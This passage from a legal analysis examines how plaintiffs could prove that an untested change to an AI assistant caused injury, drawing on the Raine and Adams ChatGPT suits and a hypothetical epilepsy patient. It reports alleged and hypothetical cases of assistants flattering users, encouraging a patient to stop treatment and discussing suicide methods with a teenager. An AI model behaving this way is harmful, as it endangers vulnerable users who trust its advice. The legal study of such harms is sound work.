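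Few behavior changes are as easy to catch. The May 2025 edit to Grok may come closest, because a few ordinary questions would probably have exposed it. In the epilepsy case, a tester would have to think of asking about medicine to find the fault, and the assistant might give a sensible answer the first time. A plaintiff who uses Delta's argument should be ready to name the test and show that it would have revealed the problem. Otherwise, she may prove ordinary negligence at most.

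In other respects her case may be stronger than Delta's. CrowdStrike can argue that it has to send out new rules quickly to keep up with attackers, whereas a company that wants its assistant to sound warmer can usually spend another day testing. CrowdStrike also learned of its mistake almost at once and withdrew the update in 78 minutes. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took days, even though users complained right away. If the harm had been confined to private conversations with patients, the company might not have heard about it for weeks. The company has more reason to test such a change before release because it cannot rely on users to report the damage.

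## Proving that the missing test caused the injury

Suppose a jury decides that a company should have tested a change to its assistant and did not. The plaintiff can still lose, because she must also prove that the missing test led to her injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that negligence claims over such harm will probably turn on causation and on the facts of each case. When the carelessness was a failure to test, causation involves four questions:

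- Did the change produce the assistant's behavior?
- Would a reasonable test have revealed that behavior?
- Would the company then have stopped or repaired the change?
- Did the behavior cause the injury?

The woman with epilepsy needs a yes to all four questions. If each yes were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting all four would be only 41 percent. Judges rarely ask jurors to multiply probabilities like this, but a defense lawyer can get a similar effect by raising a little doubt about each one.

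### Did the change produce the behavior?

The woman's expert can start by replaying her logged messages on the old and new versions. The expert has to run each version hundreds of times and compare how often it gives the bad answer, because an assistant's output is partly random and the same message may produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

Suppose again that the old version encourages 1 percent of patients who plan to stop treatment, and the new version encourages 20 percent. Of every 20 patients the new version encourages, about one would have received a similar answer anyway, so the change is 95 percent likely to be responsible for any one of those answers. If the rate had risen only from 15 to 20 percent, the likelihood would be 25 percent, and the woman would probably lose even though the update had made the assistant worse. The rate has to more than double before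 the change is the more likely explanation for a single bad answer. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), in which families blamed a drug for birth defects.

Long conversations are harder to replay. If the expert gives the old version the whole transcript, including the new version's flattering replies, the old version may continue in the same tone. If the old version writes its own replies from the start, the user's later messages no longer fit them. The expert can compare the versions' replies one message at a time, or have another model play the user, but neither method reproduces what would have happened if the user had talked to the old version.

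Memory features also make causation harder to prove. If the assistant had stored a note that the woman hated being lectured, both versions might have congratulated her. The expert therefore needs the stored facts as they stood that evening, the system prompt, and any documents the assistant retrieved.

Companies also make several changes at once and show different versions to different users, so the woman needs records of which version she got. With two overlapping changes, the expert can test four combinations: neither change, each one alone, and both. Ten changes would give 1,024 combinations. But she may not have to separate their effects. If the bad answer required two changes together, as OpenAI's early assessment suggested for its April 2025 update, removing either one would have prevented it. Separating them matters mainly if the company tested only one of them properly.

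Dates alone are weaker evidence than a replay, as *Raine* shows. Adam Raine's parents point to a sharp rise in his use of ChatGPT after OpenAI revised its rules on self-harm in February 2025. But Edelson PC also alleges that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January, so the revision cannot explain how that began. OpenAI's earlier revision came in May 2024, four months before he began using ChatGPT regularly, so there is no earlier period of regular use to compare. And a teenager in worsening distress might have sent more messages about self-harm to any version of ChatGPT.

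### Would a reasonable test have revealed it?

If a behavior appears in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that one conversation doesn't show it is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* independent conversations shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a tester who runs *n* conversations finds it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behavior appears in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 300 conversations has a 26 percent chance of finding it, a test of 693 is just more likely than not to find it, and a test of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. If jurors think a careful company would have tested 300 conversations, the plaintiff loses on causation, even though the company was careless to test none. If they think it would have tested 1,000, the chance of detection is 63 percent and she can win. Arguing for a larger test therefore strengthens the plaintiff's case on causation, but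 she has to persuade the jury that reasonable care required a test that large.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, that the behavior is as common in the test as in real use, and that the grader, whether a person or another model, recognizes it every time. If the grader misses half the bad answers, the tester needs 1,386 conversations for an even chance of catching the behavior. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers would also produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 conversations, alongside three real problems, and someone would have to read every flagged answer.

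Which conversations a test includes can matter far more than how many. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 mentions a plan to stop treatment, and the changed assistant encourages 20 percent of those patients to stop. A random sample of 3,000 ordinary conversations would have a 0.6 percent chance of revealing the problem. Twenty test conversations about stopping treatment would have a 98.8 percent chance, provided they were varied enough to count as independent.

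The same arithmetic helps the Raines. In its answer to their suit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says GPT-4o passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before release. The parents rely on the model's later score of 73.5 percent in longer conversations about self-harm. If it performed about as well in May 2024, it would have failed about one such conversation in four, and a test of 10 would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing a failure. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike's update would have crashed any computer a tester tried, in which case testing one would have been enough.

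The court in *Valentine* refused to speculate about research that a manufacturer had never done, but a plaintiff suing over an AI assistant can sometimes run the missing test years later. If the company has kept the changed version, an expert can run it and count the bad answers. The test has to be one that a careful company would have designed before releasing the change. An expert who knows about the seizure will think to ask about epilepsy, but the company's testers wouldn't have known about it and might have asked about back pain instead.

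In some states, a patient whose doctor carelessly reduced the chance of recovery can claim for the lost chance even if it was below 50 percent. Under this rule, the plaintiff would receive 26 percent of her damages for the missing test of 300 conversations. However, courts mostly limit the rule to medical malpractice, and a California appeals court rejected it even there in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). The usual all-or-nothing rule is awkward for a faulty update because everyone the update injured would base their claim on the same missing test. If the test had only a 26 percent chance of preventing their injuries, they could all lose, and the company would pay nothing for skipping the test.

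### Would the company have stopped the change?

A company that never ran the test may argue that its managers would have released the change whatever the result. Courts do not normally let a defendant escape liability by claiming it would have been careless again. In *Bolitho*, the English case on professional practice, a doctor failed to come to a child who was struggling to breathe, and said she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that the hospital would still be liable if leaving out the tube would have been negligent. The claim failed because, on the medical evidence, leaving it out would not have been negligent.

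By that reasoning, the woman with epilepsy has to show what a careful manager would have done with the test result. If testing had shown that the assistant encouraged four out of 20 patients to stop treatment, a careful manager would have held the change back. If it had shown one slightly tactless answer in 3,000, a reasonable company might have released the change and planned a correction, in which case the missing test would have made no difference.

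The company's other decisions are also evidence of whether it would have acted on a failed test. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior in tests, which suggests that the company acts on bad results. But it launched the April 2025 update despite some testers' misgivings. Few defense lawyers would want to tell a jury that their client would have ignored a failed test, because that could support punitive damages.

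If managers overrode a warning, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a test would have revealed the problem, because the careless act is the release itself. Without it, she would have been using the old version. The company will dispute how clear the warning was and whether it covered the behavior that hurt her. For example, a complaint that the April 2025 model praised people too much is not obviously a warning about bad medical advice.

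Microsoft may also have been able to stop the release of GPT-4o. The bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut testing short but still approved the model through a joint safety board.

### When courts accept weaker proof

Gabriel Weil sees these difficulties as a reason for strict liability. He argues that a plaintiff may prove a developer tested too little and still be unable to connect the missing test to the injury, because nobody can trace a bad answer through the model's inner workings.

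Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when requiring ordinary proof would defeat a whole group of people with good claims. In failure-to-warn cases, for example, many courts presume that the plaintiff would have followed a proper warning. He also relies on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). In that case, a woman took twice the maximum dose of a drug because of a naval hospital's mistake, and she later developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may find that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs.

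*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which he also cites, could matter more in San Francisco because it comes from the California Supreme Court. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A company that skips a test similarly deprives an injured user of the evidence the test would have produced. But the motel had broken a safety statute, and no statute requires most behavioral tests, so a court might not extend the rule to skipped tests.

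Jurors also tend to decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict. Ramakrishnan therefore expects a judge who has seen strong evidence of carelessness to send the case to the jury even if the evidence of causation is thin. None of this would help a plaintiff if a replay showed that the old version gave the same answer just as often.

### Did the behavior cause the injury?

The woman with epilepsy was already planning to stop her medicine when she asked the assistant about it, so the company will argue that she would have stopped anyway. She has to show that a sensible answer would have changed her mind. It would help if she had earlier followed the assistant's advice to see a doctor, or if she had written after this exchange that its reply settled her decision. Her neurologist would also have to testify that the medicine would probably have prevented the seizure.

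Even when an assistant's answer contributed to an injury, someone else's later act can be a superseding cause, which relieves the company of liability. Courts have traditionally treated suicide this way. The law firm Tyson & Mendes expects OpenAI to argue in *Raine* that suicide is a personal and unforeseeable act, and perhaps to cite cases about books on suicide. But California recognizes an exception. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a negligent defendant can be liable if it caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control a suicidal impulse.

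Under the newer approach of the Restatement (Third), courts ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. This favors the families. If a company should test how its assistant answers suicidal users because some of them may die, such a death is one of the risks that made skipping the test careless. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) favors OpenAI, because the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to prevent his death. The Raines can answer that they accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide, which is worse than failing to prevent it.

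OpenAI answered their complaint on November 25, 2025. It said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. OpenAI also argued that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused the harm "in whole or in part," as quoted by Futurism. It cited its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass its safeguards.

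The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," Carrier Management (2025) reported. The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. No court is known to have decided between these accounts.

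Neither side's numbers settle whether the missing test caused his death. A hundred referrals to help do not make up for one answer that encouraged him, but they make it harder to prove that a better-tested assistant would have saved him. His earlier suicidal thoughts suggest another cause, though they also made the danger easier to foresee. A careful tester would have included users who already had such thoughts.

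Misuse is a weak defense if the company should have expected it. In California, misuse of a product relieves the maker of liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is foreseeable that teenagers will get around an assistant's safeguards. If a particular trick failed on the old version but worked on the new one, the misuse would even support the claim that the change was dangerous.

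Courts treat third-party crimes in much the same way. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the risk of that crime made its conduct negligent. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people. The victims of the Florida State University shooting could use that decision against OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that it can't lock up an assistant the way a laboratory locks up anthrax, because an assistant is useful only if the public can reach it, and that most of what the assistant told the gunman was available elsewhere.

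### Dividing the fault

Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault and reduce the plaintiff's damages by her share. Suppose the woman's losses are $1 million and the jury finds her 30 percent at fault for stopping her tablets without calling her doctor. She would recover $700,000 in California. If she were 60 percent at fault, she would still recover $400,000 in California but generally nothing in a Florida negligence case, because Florida changed its rule in 2023. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, such as Alabama, being even 1 percent at fault could defeat her claim.

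A jury would judge a 16-year-old by what a reasonably careful 16-year-old would do. An assistant's persuasiveness should also reduce the user's share of the fault, since it is odd to call someone careless for believing a product the company had just made more convincing.

The Adams killing shows how complicated dividing fault can be. The Answer San Diego reports that separate law firms are suing for the estates of Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. Jurors could count his conduct against his estate's claim, but nothing Adams did would reduce hers. In California, a negligent company could still ask jurors to assign Soelberg most of the fault for her death. The company would then owe only its own percentage of the damages for harms such as grief, but it could owe all of the damages for financial losses.

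### Test records, logs and old versions

Through discovery, a plaintiff can demand test results, release approvals, staff messages and a prompt's edit history. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that even defendants who win may have to hand over records of internal testing and risk assessments. Companies can seek protection for trade secrets, or have lawyers commission a test and claim the report is privileged. That privilege covers communications with the lawyers, so it would not stop the plaintiff's expert from running the same test. Focal News reports that Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees all 33 coordinated ChatGPT suits. One set of OpenAI's records could therefore serve every family.

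To replay a conversation, the company must have kept the log, the model's weights, the system prompt, the surrounding code and the settings that control randomness. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, for as long as the company exists, but weights alone would not reproduce the behavior caused by a bad prompt edit.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence. If it loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can order steps to repair the harm to the plaintiff's case. The judge may tell jurors to assume the records were unfavorable to the company only if it meant to keep the plaintiff from using them. An injured user therefore has reason to write to the company quickly and name the versions she wants it to keep.

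A copyright dispute shows how contentious preserving chat logs can be. In January 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep all of ChatGPT's output logs (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). She asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. In May she ordered it to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, and a district judge left the order in place (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). OpenAI objected that the order endangered users' privacy. In October, Wang ended the requirement for logs created after September 26, with a few exceptions (Mashable, *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs*, 2025).

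An injury plaintiff could ask for much less, because she needs only her own conversations and an anonymized sample of similar ones that shows how often each version misbehaved.

### Repairs made afterward

Companies usually fix a fault after it hurts someone, and the law is designed not to discourage this. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures, including rollbacks, safer prompts and new tests, to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. But plaintiffs can use these measures to contradict a witness or to show that a disputed precaution was feasible. If an OpenAI witness testified that nobody could test for sycophancy, the plaintiff's lawyer could bring up the tests OpenAI adopted in 2025.

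The rule doesn't mention causation, and some courts have admitted evidence of later repairs to prove it. If the bad answers stopped on the day the company restored the old version, that is good evidence the change caused them. A judge might still exclude the evidence if jurors were likely to treat the rollback as a confession. The rule also doesn't cover measures taken before the plaintiff was hurt. Someone injured during OpenAI's rollback on April 28, 2025, could use the previous night's prompt edit as evidence that the company already knew of the danger.

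California's equivalent, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, applies to negligence but not to strict product liability, as the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT. The parents could offer those controls as evidence of a defective design, and the judge could tell jurors to ignore them when deciding whether OpenAI had been careless. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the parents would lose their product claims and could no longer use the controls to show a defect.

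### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing applies to proving causation as well as carelessness. Test records may help an injured person prove that the assistant caused the harm, and records showing that the company knew of the danger expose the company to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive not to investigate. Regulators in many other industries counteract this incentive by requiring tests, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI developers.

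He thinks strict liability could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let anyone download a model or to run it only on its own servers, which keep logs. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved, so the riskier release protects the developer better from lawsuits. Under negligence law, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will call the release careless. Strict liability removes that counterweight, because it doesn't depend on carelessness, but leaves the advantage in place. An assistant company that promptly deletes its old versions gains a similar advantage, because nobody can run them again.

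The usual reply is that deliberate ignorance can be careless, because negligence law judges a company by what it should have known. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If managers suspected a problem and canceled a test to avoid confirming it, jurors could find something worse than negligence. In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it.

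The temptation is also weaker when the test comes before release. A company that finds and repairs the fault prevents the injury that someone could have sued over. Test results are most dangerous to a company that releases the change anyway or discovers the fault in a version people are already using.

But the rule about what a company should have known only helps prove carelessness. The plaintiff must still show what the missing test would have found. If the company has deleted the version of the assistant that answered her, she may need a court to shift the burden of proof, as in *Haft*.
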